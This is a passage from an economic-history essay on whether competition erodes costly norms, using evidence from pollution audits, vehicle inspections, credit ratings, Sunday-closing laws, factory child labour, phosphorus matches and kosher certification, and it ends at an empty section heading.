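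Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants and changed four things for a randomly chosen half:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
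- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Their auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73 per cent of readings just below it. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found 59 per cent above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

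The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business.

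The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly through cleaner waste water, but the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because accurate reports changed what plants did only where a serious penalty was likely. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70 per cent of the time. For pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent of cases.

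The new system had gaps. In both groups, about three in ten plants submitted no audit report in a given year. The regulator was also unusually willing to help. It approved the changes and took part in the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. An agency that did not want accurate reports might have gained less from the same reform.

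Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 a plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. Most of that benefit goes to people outside the plant, so a plant had little commercial reason to adopt the system on its own.

### Enforcement by large customers

A gatekeeper can enforce a rule when the state does not. In 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. The government then required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining, and the state did little to enforce the law.

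Twenty-nine clothing buyers, including Walmart, Target and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. European buyers signed a separate agreement with unions, the Accord. A factory that failed to comply with the Alliance's programmes could lose all 29 buyers at once, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years.

For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with the Alliance to randomise the order in which it made factories comply with the committee law. The experiment covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In 41 of them, the Alliance trained committee members and then monitored the committee closely for six months, while the other 43 waited. Each monitored factory had to agree a plan, send proof within two or three days of each required activity and accept inspections, some of them unannounced.

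About five months after the start, 56 per cent of the committees in the first group had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 per cent in the second. Boudreau combined many such measures and found that compliance with the law had risen by 0.22 standard deviations. Physical safety and safety awareness improved by about 0.16 standard deviations. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, about 15 per cent fewer workers visited the clinic each day, though the evidence is weaker. Boudreau found no significant effect on wages or employment and no sign that productivity fell.

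The committees were therefore probably cheap to run, which makes them a mild test of whether a costly norm can survive. Even so, some factories complied only on paper. Of the 36 factories that had started the programme by the second visit, 13 had committees that had not done a risk assessment, although the Alliance's records showed that they had. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. A gatekeeper that relies on documents can therefore fail to notice that factories are not following the norm.

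Well-managed factories made most of the gains. Poorly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A threat may have little effect on a firm that does not know how to comply. Four or five months after the second visit, when the close monitoring had ended, the first group still complied better with the law. It was also still ahead on safety, but that difference could have been due to chance.

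Boudreau measured the effect of adding training and close monitoring to the threat of suspension. Every factory in both groups already faced that threat through the Alliance's other programmes, so the experiment does not show the effect of the threat itself.

### Why selection is hard to see in an experiment

Random assignment rules out self-selection, which affects most evidence about surviving norms. Plants in Gujarat did not choose the new audit system, so the fall in pollution cannot be explained by more responsible owners having signed up for it. But a norm can change conduct for two years and still disappear over twenty through selection. Laboratory experiments leave out this selection almost entirely, since a student who turns down 10 euros ends up slightly poorer but is not replaced by someone less scrupulous.

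The Gujarat trial came closer, because plants under the new system had to compete with plants that still chose their own auditors. About six months after the last audits, researchers surveyed 88.8 per cent of the plants under the new system and 83.8 per cent of the others. Most of the missing plants had closed, so stricter auditing did not visibly drive plants out of business.

Two years is a short time for selection to work, however. If the two firms in the earlier example, with costs of 95 and 98, start out the same size, the one that ignores the norm is only about 6 per cent larger after two years. A trial with a few hundred plants of very different sizes would probably miss that difference, even if the difference later decided which firms survived.

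Enforcement can also weaken over time. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. A longer trial could check for that, but researchers can hardly run a trial that opens half an industry to foreign competitors or repeals a law for randomly chosen firms. Governments, however, have opened whole markets and repealed protective laws for their own reasons, and decades of records exist for the affected firms.

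## What happened when rivals entered or a protecting law was repealed

Texas began letting most shops open on Sundays in 1985. Suppose weekly churchgoing in such a state falls from 30 to 25 per cent of adults after the law changes. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because churchgoing may have been declining everywhere. If it fell from 30 to 28 per cent over the same years in states that kept their laws, the change of law accounts for 3 of the 5 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

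The method assumes that, without the new law, both groups of states would have changed by the same amount. That may be false, because places that change their laws may already differ from places that do not. Legislators might allow Sunday trading because voters have stopped going to church, and a new competitor might enter a market because the established firms already do poor work. Researchers can look for signs of this by checking whether the two groups were already diverging before the change, whether an effect also appears when they pretend the change happened earlier, and whether outcomes that the change should not affect also shifted.

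### Vehicle inspectors with rivals down the street

New York State requires cars to pass a yearly emissions test and licenses private garages to carry it out. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot attract customers by charging less, but they can do so by passing cars that should fail. Honest testing is a costly norm because owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage may earn over a thousand dollars a year from servicing and repairing one customer's car.

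Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by the number of other test stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. After they allowed for the neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage, each extra rival raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, one more rival led garages to pass roughly one in eighty of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

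This study compares crowded and isolated garages in the same years, not the same garages before and after a rival arrived. Cars or drivers in crowded places might simply be different. Bennett and his co-authors had three ways to check:

- Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. They did not pass more cars when other garages were near.
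- A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer just before the test, but wiping also resets the computer's self-checks. The rules allow two incomplete self-checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so older cars are easier to cheat on. An extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages. Competition did not raise their pass rate.

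An innocent difference between neighbourhoods is unlikely to explain all three results. New garages responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did, and 40 per cent of new garages stopped testing within a year. That fits Alchian's argument about selection, since a newcomer with few customers may not survive long enough for honesty to become profitable. The state enforced its rules, but in 2010 it revoked only 66 licences and suspended 109.

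Evidence from Chile comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found that vehicle inspectors there began to misreport results as soon as they faced competition. Giving each local market to a single inspector lowered approval rates and emissions without making the service worse, and firms could still compete to be that inspector. Like the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, this arrangement stops customers from choosing whoever is most lenient.

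### A third credit-rating agency

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, on a scale from AAA down to D, for default. The company pays for the rating and wants a high one, because that makes borrowing cheaper, while investors use the rating for free and want it to be accurate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business in the United States, until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

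Fitch's average share in real estate rose from 17 per cent in 1995–2000 to 42 per cent in 2001–2006, but in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12 to 15 per cent. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used such differences between industries to see how Moody's and S&P responded to Fitch's growth. Their main sample contains 19,630 yearly ratings of companies.

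When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies' ratings rose by an average of 0.19 of a step. This is equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step, such as from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the increase was equivalent to about one company in nine moving up a step, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

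Ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with a poor ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good ("investment-grade") one, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

Becker and Milbourn use Klein and Leffler's argument about reputation to explain this, saying that competition from Fitch reduced the future profits a good reputation could bring. Inaccurate ratings also take a long time to expose, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or even twenty years before the bonds fall due.

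Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's borrowing or profits, which is evidence against the possibility that Fitch grew fastest where ratings were about to rise anyway. Default also had not become harder to predict in general, since forecasts based on companies' accounts were as accurate as before. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), which allowed for unobserved differences between industries, found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings.

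Evidence on ratings of government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another rival, DBRS, did. The evidence that competition corrupted ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence that it corrupted vehicle inspections, where researchers could check for cheating more directly.

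### When shops could open on Sundays

Many American states once had blue laws, which banned most shops from trading on Sundays. These laws removed two reasons to skip church, shopping and paid work, without requiring anyone to attend.

A shopkeeper loses much less money by keeping a day of rest if every shop has to close. Suppose a town has two furniture shops, and families spend the same amount on furniture however long the shops are open. If both close on Sundays, each makes 700 a week. If only one opens, it takes 100 of the other's business and pays 50 in extra wages, so it makes 750 and its rival makes 600. If both open, neither gains business but both pay the extra wages, so each makes 650. Each owner makes more by opening, whatever the other does, but when both open, each makes 50 less than if both had closed. A law that imposes the same duty to close on both shops removes the problem.

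Among real shopkeepers, small businesses were more likely to support these laws, but shops of similar size in the same state sometimes took opposite sides. Some owners probably expected longer hours to bring in new business, which the example rules out. Economists have also disagreed about whether repeal reduced shops' profits.

In *The Church vs. the Mall* (2006), Gruber and Hungerman studied how repealing Sunday-closing laws affected churchgoing, using survey answers from 11,720 Catholics and Protestants between 1973 and 1998. Ten of the states in their sample repealed their laws during those years, and six that had already done so served as the comparison. After repeal, average attendance fell by 0.21 points, or about 5 per cent, on a scale from 0 (never attends) to 8 (attends several times a week).

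Accounts of this study often give a larger drop in attendance. Morin (2006), in *The Devil's New Playground*, quotes Hungerman as saying that the share of people who attended at least weekly fell from about 37 to 32 per cent. That figure does not appear in the working paper, which estimates that the share attending every week fell by 3.5 points and the share attending more often fell by 0.4, a combined drop of about 4 points. The journal version, *The Church Versus the Mall* (2008), also concludes that attendance and donations fell.

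Few people gave up church altogether. The share who never attended hardly changed, while the share who went once or twice a year and the share who went several times a year each rose by about 2 percentage points. Jindani and Young's model allows for this kind of partial decline.

Gruber and Hungerman checked whether churchgoing was already falling where legislators repealed the laws. They found no drop in the two years before repeal, and their estimate of repeal's effect grew when they allowed each state its own long-term trend. Membership of church groups fell after repeal, but membership of other clubs did not, so people were not simply withdrawing from social life. The reasons for repeal also varied. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld Sunday laws but left them open to challenge if their lists of banned goods made no sense. Some lists were easy to challenge, such as the one in Arkansas, which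 let a shop sell film and flashbulbs on a Sunday but not a camera.

The evidence on donations is weaker. In a survey of household spending, annual religious giving fell by about $110 from an average of $434 after repeal, but only three states in the survey repealed their laws, and the drop could be due to chance. In church accounts, which cover more states and go back to 1950, spending per member in four large denominations fell by about 6 per cent after repeal, though the estimate halves without the Southern Baptists.

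Repeal seems to have weakened other norms too. Heavy drinking rose by 5.5 percentage points more among young adults who had attended church in 1979 than among those who had not. *Does Church Attendance Cause People to Vote?* (2015) found that voter turnout fell by about 1 percentage point after repeal.

Churchgoers did not have to compete to stay in business, so these studies do not directly test selection among firms. But they suggest that many people attended church partly because the law limited what else they could do on Sunday mornings, and attended less once it was repealed.

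### Germany's master craftsmen

Until 2004, a German who wanted to open a tiling business, a bakery or almost any other craft firm first had to qualify as a master by passing an advanced examination, after about three years of basic training and some time in work. A reform that year removed the requirement in 53 trades, which contained only about 9 per cent of craft firms, and kept it in the other 41.

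Earlier research described in Runst and Thomä (2018), *Does occupational deregulation affect in-company vocational training?*, found a marked rise in both firm openings and closures in the deregulated trades. The new firms were small. Between 1995 and 2008, the number of firms with fewer than five employees rose by 125 per cent in the deregulated trades and by 60 per cent in other trades.

The costly norm here is training apprentices. A firm pays to teach a young worker, who may then leave for a competitor or, since the reform, start a competing business. The government expected the reform to increase training, while critics predicted a decline. An earlier study, with data up to 2008, found almost no effect. Runst and Thomä, with data up to 2016, found that the reform had reduced training.

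A later study argues that the earlier one stopped too soon. A German firm needs a licence to train apprentices, and passing the master's examination provides one. Before 2004, every owner already had the licence, so it added nothing to the cost of taking on an apprentice. After the reform, an owner without a master's certificate would have had to take a separate examination, but the government had suspended that requirement until 2009, so the full cost appeared only five years after the reform.

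Runst and Thomä attribute most of the decline to this licence. They also expected very small firms to train less, and owners to invest less in workers who could now leave and become rivals, but consider these effects less important. Because the reform made the norm more expensive for new firms as well as increasing competition, Germany is not a clear example of competition driving out a norm.

Much less is known about the quality of the work. Closures rose, which may mean some new owners were less capable, but firms fail for many reasons besides poor work. *Regulatory Effects of the Amendment to the HwO in 2004* (Rostam-Afschar, 2015) discusses service quality and proposes survey questions to make such reforms easier to evaluate. ifh Göttingen (2019), a small-business research institute that employed both Runst and Thomä, weighed the benefits of easier entry against the harm to training and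 recommended restoring the master's requirement. It gave training more weight because training is important to innovation across the country.

In 2020, Germany restored the requirement in 12 of the 53 trades, including tiling, parquet laying and organ building. Firms that had opened without a master since 2004 could continue without one. New owners in those trades must therefore pay a cost that some established competitors never paid.

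### What the customer was paying for

Competition seems to push firms towards whatever the paying customer wants. A driver wants to pass an emissions test and a company wants a high rating for its bonds, so more competition can make inspectors and rating agencies less honest. The driver and the company are examples of Dewatripont and Tirole's third kind of buyer, who prefers a seller that behaves worse. The harm falls mostly on other people, who breathe the exhaust or buy the bonds.

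Competition can also promote honesty if the payer wants it. Becker and Milbourn point to research finding that stock analysts' work improved with competition. Investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon find out whether a forecast was right.

The effect of competition depends on more than who pays. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of agencies that rate insurance companies, which found that ratings became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, the only established agency. A second agency may improve ratings even where a third would make them worse.

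Competition can also help people who are not customers, if customers care about them. In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (2023), Aghion, Bénabou, Martin and Roulet studied 8,562 firms in the car industry that filed patents in 42 countries between 1998 and 2012. Firms that sold to more environmentally concerned populations were more likely to develop clean technology, such as electric engines, and this effect was stronger where competition was fiercer. In their model, this happens because a greener car lets a firm escape direct competition with its rivals. The study measured patents rather than emissions, but the result is good evidence for the buyer premium and contradicts any general rule that competition destroys costly norms.

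Customers in the German trades had less reason to reward the costly norm than car buyers, who can compare engines and often enjoy being seen in a clean car. Someone who hires a tiler cares whether the floor is level, and will probably find out if it isn't, but has little reason to ask whether the tiler trains apprentices. Shoppers also had little reason to pay more at a store that closed on Sundays, since the closing inconvenienced them and benefited its staff and their churches.

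## Labour standards: factory hours, child labour and poisonous matches

Like Sunday shoppers, buyers of Victorian crockery had little reason to reward scrupulous employers, in this case those who kept young children out of the workshop. In the early 1860s, about 4,500 children aged eight to twelve worked in the Staffordshire potteries, according to a minister speaking in an 1864 parliamentary debate (Hansard, *Bill 55 Second Reading*). They worked eleven or twelve hours a day under the best masters and up to fourteen under the worst. Many of them turned a potter's wheel or carried moulds of wet clay into drying rooms as hot as 120 or 130 degrees Fahrenheit (about 50 Celsius).

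### The potters' memorial

Twenty-six of the district's leading firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, deplored this in a petition to the government. They blamed the work for stunted growth, lung disease and ignorance, but thought they could not end it by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers", because only some employers would consent. They asked for an inquiry and a law, much as some AI executives have asked for regulation.

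The Children's Employment Commission, a government inquiry into trades outside the existing factory laws, printed the memorial in its first report. Hansard records that the Home Secretary received the report in June 1863. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx cited page 322 of the report as evidence that competition prevented employers from limiting children's hours voluntarily. He dated the memorial to early 1863, but it may be older, since in it the firms asked the government to appoint a commission.

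The magazine *Once a Week* counted 180 potteries in the district that September, so most owners had probably not signed. Competition was only part of the difficulty, because the children usually worked for an adult potter who hired them himself. Many of these men idled on Monday and Tuesday and made up the time later in the week, keeping the children late into the night. The owners feared that if they interfered, the men would revolt and hold up their orders. A law would therefore have helped the owners control their own workers as well as their competitors.

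The firms' representatives in Parliament wanted a ban on employing children under ten and resisted the "half-time" system of the Factory Acts, under which younger children split the day between work and school. Parliament nevertheless applied the Factory Acts to the potteries and several other trades in 1864. One member who supported the bill called such laws "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad".

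Marx described an agreement among cotton mills in Blackburn to work shorter hours for a fixed period that ended in November 1871. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

### Who wanted the Factory Acts?

By then, textile mills had worked under such laws for decades. An Act of 1819 set a minimum age of nine in cotton mills, but the Act of 1833 was the first to provide paid inspectors. It banned work under the age of nine, capped the working day at nine hours for children up to thirteen and required two hours of schooling (Özgür, 2012, *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act*). In 1844, Parliament cut the working day of the youngest children to six and a half hours, and in 1847 it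 limited women and young people to ten.

Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argued that leading manufacturers wanted the 1833 Act because it would hurt their smaller competitors. The largest mills mostly ran on steam, while many smaller ones ran on water and so lost working time to droughts and floods. Janet Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) explains that these water-powered mills also relied more on children. Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, estimated from inspectors' reports that the proportion of children was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones.

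A rule that applies to every firm can still cost some firms more than others. Suppose a limit on children's hours adds 1 to a steam mill's cost per unit and 3 to a water mill's, and the price of yarn rises by 2 as output falls. The steam mill then earns 1 more per unit, while the water mill earns 1 less. The steam mill's owner therefore has a commercial reason to defend the law, regardless of his views on child labour.

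That gives the owners of large mills a motive, but other people had motives too. The economist Nassau Senior thought in 1837 that adult spinners had campaigned for children because they hoped to shorten their own hours and raise their wages. Karl Polanyi, writing in 1944, credited landowners who were at odds with the mill owners over food prices. Small firms in Blackburn also favoured regulation. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, describes small mills and water mills as the worst places for children but says they were already dying out. If so, competition was removing some of the worst employers before the inspectors arrived.

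### What the British laws changed

The 1833 Act seems to have had a large effect at first. According to inspectors' returns cited by the economic historian Tuttle, the share of cotton workers who were under thirteen fell from 13.4 per cent in 1835, just before inspectors began to enforce the law, to 4.7 per cent in 1838. Wages and machinery rarely change enough in three years to explain such a fall. But some of it may have been false reporting, since a child who passed for thirteen could work longer hours.

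The share then rose again, from 4.6 per cent in 1850 to 10.4 per cent in 1869, while the half-time rules were in force. The laws had shortened children's working day, but children were still profitable to employ. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) compares two cotton firms' records with the 1851 census and finds that the census missed a third of the children in factories. It concludes that neither new technology nor the early Factory Acts reduced factory child labour quickly or effectively. A later article by You and Tertzakian puts the number of children under thirteen in textile factories in 1851 at nearly 60,000.

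In a passage quoted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek, Nardinelli attributed the long-term decline in child labour to machines that reduced the demand for children and rising incomes that reduced the supply, not to the Factory Acts. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) adds that children's share of the cotton workforce had already fallen significantly before the early 1830s, as mills found more adults with factory experience.

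These findings conflict less if we separate hours from employment. The Acts probably explain much of the sudden fall after 1835, as well as the shorter day and half-timers' schooling. They don't explain the eventual disappearance of child labour well, because the number of young children in the mills could still rise under them. Incomes, machinery and the compulsory schooling introduced in the 1870s explain it better.

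Enforcement mattered as much as the wording of a law. In 1863, Lord Shaftesbury, a leading campaigner for factory reform, told the House of Lords that people in country districts openly broke the law against sending boys up chimneys to sweep them. According to Hansard, he complained that householders insisted on boys rather than machines and that magistrates would not impose the proper penalties. About 2,000 boys, some only five years old, still did the work, though hardly any of them were in London.

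Even inspectors' reports can be wrong about a law's effects. An Act of 1860 barred boys aged ten and eleven from coal mines unless a schoolmaster certified that they could read and write. School inspectors soon called its educational rules a failure, because boys got certificates they did not deserve or went to other jobs instead of school. But Milner (2026), in *The Long-term Effects of Child Labour Legislation*, linked census records across decades and found that the Act increased schooling among miners' children, who were also more likely to enter skilled occupations as adults.

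### The white-phosphorus match

Parliament also regulated match-making in 1864. Manufacturers had used white phosphorus since the 1830s because it made a cheap match that would light on any rough surface. Its fumes caused a disease that workers called "phossy jaw", in which the jawbone died and became infected. A surgeon might have to remove the jaw to save the patient's life. A Viennese surgeon identified the disease in 1845. The Children's Employment Commission's inspector visited 48 British match works and found only 14 tolerably safe. The law of 1864 required better ventilation and banned meals in the workrooms, but it let firms keep using white phosphorus.

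Match makers already had an alternative in red phosphorus, which is far less toxic. In the 1850s Swedish manufacturers put it on the side of the box to make the safety match, and the London firm Bryant & May bought the British rights in 1855. But many customers preferred the dangerous kind because safety matches cost more and lit only on the box, so Bryant & May sold both. The firm could probably have afforded to stop selling the dangerous ones. In her 1888 exposé of conditions at its factory, published shortly before the women there went on strike, the journalist Annie Besant reported that it had paid shareholders a 23 per cent dividend the year before.

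The Salvation Army, a Christian charity, tried to compete by selling safer matches. In 1891 it opened a factory in east London that used only red phosphorus and paid workers 4d (old pence) per gross (144 boxes), when the usual rate was about 2½d. The extra pay added roughly a hundredth of a penny per box, so wages alone cannot explain why its matches were more expensive. Safer ingredients and the factory's small size probably mattered more. The charity urged supporters to ask their shops for its brand, "Lights in Darkest England", but too few people would pay the higher price. The factory had failed by 1901, when Bryant & May took it over. The charity was well known and had a gruesome disease to publicise, so this was a fair test of the premium buyers would pay, and that premium was too small to keep the factory open.

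Penalties did little to change the trade either. In 1898, a court fined Bryant & May about £25 for failing to report 17 cases of the disease. A new chemical made the difference that year. Two chemists at the French state match monopoly, Henri Sévène and Émile Cahen, patented a match made with phosphorus sesquisulphide. The match struck anywhere and did not rot workers' jaws. The monopoly had no domestic competitors to undercut it and switched at once. Bryant & May gave up white phosphorus by 1901.

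A country that acted alone risked losing sales to smugglers and foreign factories. Switzerland banned white phosphorus in 1879 but repealed the ban three years later, after illegal production had spread. Governments then drafted a joint treaty in 1905, but it depended on Japan, a large exporter, joining. The final Bern Convention of September 1906 dropped that condition, and seven European countries signed it. They agreed to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white-phosphorus matches, so a firm that used the safer chemical would not have to compete with poisonous matches in its home market. Britain passed its own ban in 1908, which was fully in force by the start of 1911.

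The United States did not join. In 1909 and 1910, John Andrews of the American Association for Labor Legislation, a reform group, investigated match factories and documented more than a hundred cases of phosphorus poisoning. The largest producer, the Diamond Match Company, owned the American patent on the sesquisulphide match, for which it had reportedly paid $100,000. A ban would therefore have made competitors dependent on Diamond. The company offered them licences, but they distrusted the terms. In January 1911, after President Taft publicly appealed to Diamond, it gave up the patent, allowing anyone to use the formula.

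Congress doubted that it had the power to ban a manufacturing process inside a state, so in 1912 it taxed the product instead. From July 1913, makers of white-phosphorus matches owed two cents per hundred, or ten cents on a box of 500. Nobody could sell these cheap matches at a profit under that tax, and production stopped.

The new chemical helps explain this outcome. It reduced the cost of the norm so far that the leading British firm switched to it seven years before Parliament acted. The bans then removed the firms that would have gone on using white phosphorus, which was cheaper. Governments agreed to prohibit white phosphorus only once they had a good substitute, which fits the warning of Downs and his co-authors about easy treaties. Rising incomes cannot explain the outcome, because British buyers grew richer for half a century after the safety match appeared and many still bought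 the poisonous kind.

### Child labour in the United States

American states faced a similar problem with child labour, because a mill owner who disliked one state's rules could invest in another. In an overview of the subject, Whaples dates the first restriction to 1837, when Massachusetts barred factories from employing children under fifteen who had not attended school for at least three months of the previous year. Most laws before 1880 were weak and poorly enforced. As cotton mills multiplied in the South, where rules were looser, northern manufacturers complained that they could not compete with firms that employed young children.

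In 1916, Congress tried to set the same rule for every state by banning interstate trade in goods from factories that employed children under fourteen. A majority of the Supreme Court struck down the law two years later, holding that Congress could not use its power over commerce to protect states with strict laws from unfair competition. Congress then taxed the profits of firms that employed children, but the Court struck down the tax in 1922. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it.

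During the Depression, mill owners came to see very cheap labour as a cause of ruinous price-cutting, and millions of adults were looking for work. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, trade associations wrote codes of "fair competition" that became legally binding once the president approved them. The first, for cotton textiles, set a minimum age of sixteen. The Supreme Court ended the codes in May 1935, and the federal Children's Bureau soon reported that more children of fourteen and fifteen were getting work permits, which suggests that the codes had kept some employers from hiring them. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 restored a general minimum age of sixteen for firms that sold across state lines, though it left out most farm work. The Court upheld the Act in 1941.

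Most of the decline in child labour had happened by 1938. The census recorded about 18 per cent of children aged ten to fifteen as working in 1900 and under 5 per cent in 1930. Economists have therefore examined whether state laws caused the decline. Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, used census samples from 1880 to 1910. If a minimum age of fourteen keeps children out of work, the gap in employment rates between thirteen-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds should widen more in states that adopt one than in states that do not. Moehling found little extra widening and concluded that the laws explained little of the decline.

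A newer study, Feigenbaum and Russo's *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, used the complete census returns from 1880 to 1930 rather than samples, and found that the laws had large effects. They reduced child labour in cities, especially the largest, but not in the countryside. They affected the children of immigrants and of textile and manufacturing workers most, and had little effect on Black children. Having data on far more children allowed the researchers to detect an effect in the places where inspectors had factories to visit, which a national average would partly hide. Their result is the better guide to factory work, but the decline in child labour on farms must have had other causes.

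### Does trade drive standards down?

Countries that compete for export orders could face the same pressure as American states did, with no federal government to set a common rule. If the pressure is strong, countries that trade more should protect workers less. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, studied 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002 and found that labour rights depended less on how much a country traded than on whom it sold to. Countries that exported to places with strong legal protection for unions and collective bargaining tended to have stronger laws themselves. The link was weaker for labour practices than for laws, so some of these rights may not have been enforced.

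A country's labour standards are influenced by its competitors as well as its customers. In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), Davies and Vadlamannati examined 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that countries tended to cut their labour standards when others did. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in legislation, and strongest where standards were already weak. A government under competitive pressure can send out fewer inspectors without changing its labour code. The two studies are compatible, since an exporting country can copy its customers' laws while matching its competitors' enforcement. Both rely on patterns across countries, which also share politics, neighbours and economic shocks, so neither isolates the effect of trade as well as an experiment would.

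In *Does Compliance Pay?*, Distelhorst and Locke (2018) followed about 2,000 factories in 36 countries that supplied large retailers through one sourcing company. Factories that came to meet the buyers' labour and safety standards received about 4 per cent more orders a year on average, with most of the increase in clothing. For a factory with thin margins, the extra business would cover a cheap improvement, such as clear fire exits, but hardly a large rise in wages.

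Foreign buyers can also enforce a rule without helping the people it is meant to protect. In 1993, the US Congress considered banning imports made by children. The bill never became law, but the Boston Fed's *Eliminating Child Labor* reports that Bangladeshi clothing firms dismissed an estimated 50,000 children. The threat of a ban did nothing about the poverty that had led the children to work, and some turned to crushing stone, street hustling or prostitution.

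Trade can reduce that poverty too. Edmonds and Pavcnik studied rural Vietnam in the 1990s, when the government relaxed its limits on rice exports and farmers received a higher price for their rice. Children in farming households worked less as their families' incomes rose, and the higher price accounted for almost half of the fall in rural child labour.

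## Religious observance: kosher food, Quaker trade and strict communities

A religious rule binds only believers, whereas a factory law binds every mill owner in a country. The state can extend a religious rule to everyone, as American states did with Sunday closing, but a merchant who keeps such a rule usually competes with others who do not. The congregation has no power over those rivals and can at most expel a member who breaks the rule.

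### How kosher food recovered from fraud

Jewish dietary law forbids some foods, such as pork and shellfish, requires meat to be kept apart from milk, and requires a trained slaughterer to kill animals in a set way. Kosher beef looks and tastes much like other beef, so a butcher can easily sell other beef as kosher. In Europe, Jewish community councils had the legal power to decide who could slaughter and sell kosher meat. Councils in the United States had no such power, and anyone who disliked a rabbi's ruling could join another synagogue.

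Fraud became common. According to *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton 2014), New York City's Department of Markets estimated in 1925 that 40 per cent of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not kosher. Trade and consumer groups put the share at 50 to 65 per cent. By the late 1930s, the city and state together had 16 inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses. The trade was also violent. According to the Jerusalem Post, 13 poultry distributors paid for the 1914 murder of Bernard Baff, a dealer who had testified against them about price fixing.

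Kosher meat was expensive because it needed a specialist slaughterer and constant supervision, so a butcher could profit by selling ordinary meat as kosher. Packaged food needs much less supervision. A rabbi inspects the factory at the start and then returns between once a week and once a year. If those visits cost a factory $10,000 a year and it sells a million jars, the norm costs one cent a jar. As with the white-phosphorus match, the norm survived in large part because there was a cheaper way to keep it.

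The Orthodox Union, a synagogue organisation that certifies food, persuaded manufacturers that its symbol would pay for itself. Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, who ran its certification service from 1950, told them that kosher buyers were few but concentrated in the largest cities, where extra sales would get a product a better place on the shelf. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines recalled that sales of its cake mix to ordinary shoppers rose 40 per cent in two months. The Orthodox Union certified 184 products in 1945 and more than 2,500 in 1970.

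By the time of Lytton's book *Kosher* (2013), Americans were spending over $12 billion a year on kosher food, and more than 300 organisations certified it. The five largest had over 80 per cent of the market, according to the Cato Institute. About 12 million people bought food because it was kosher, but only 8 per cent of them were religious Jews. The others chose it for reasons such as health, taste or vegetarianism.

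### Why paying the inspector has not ruined the system

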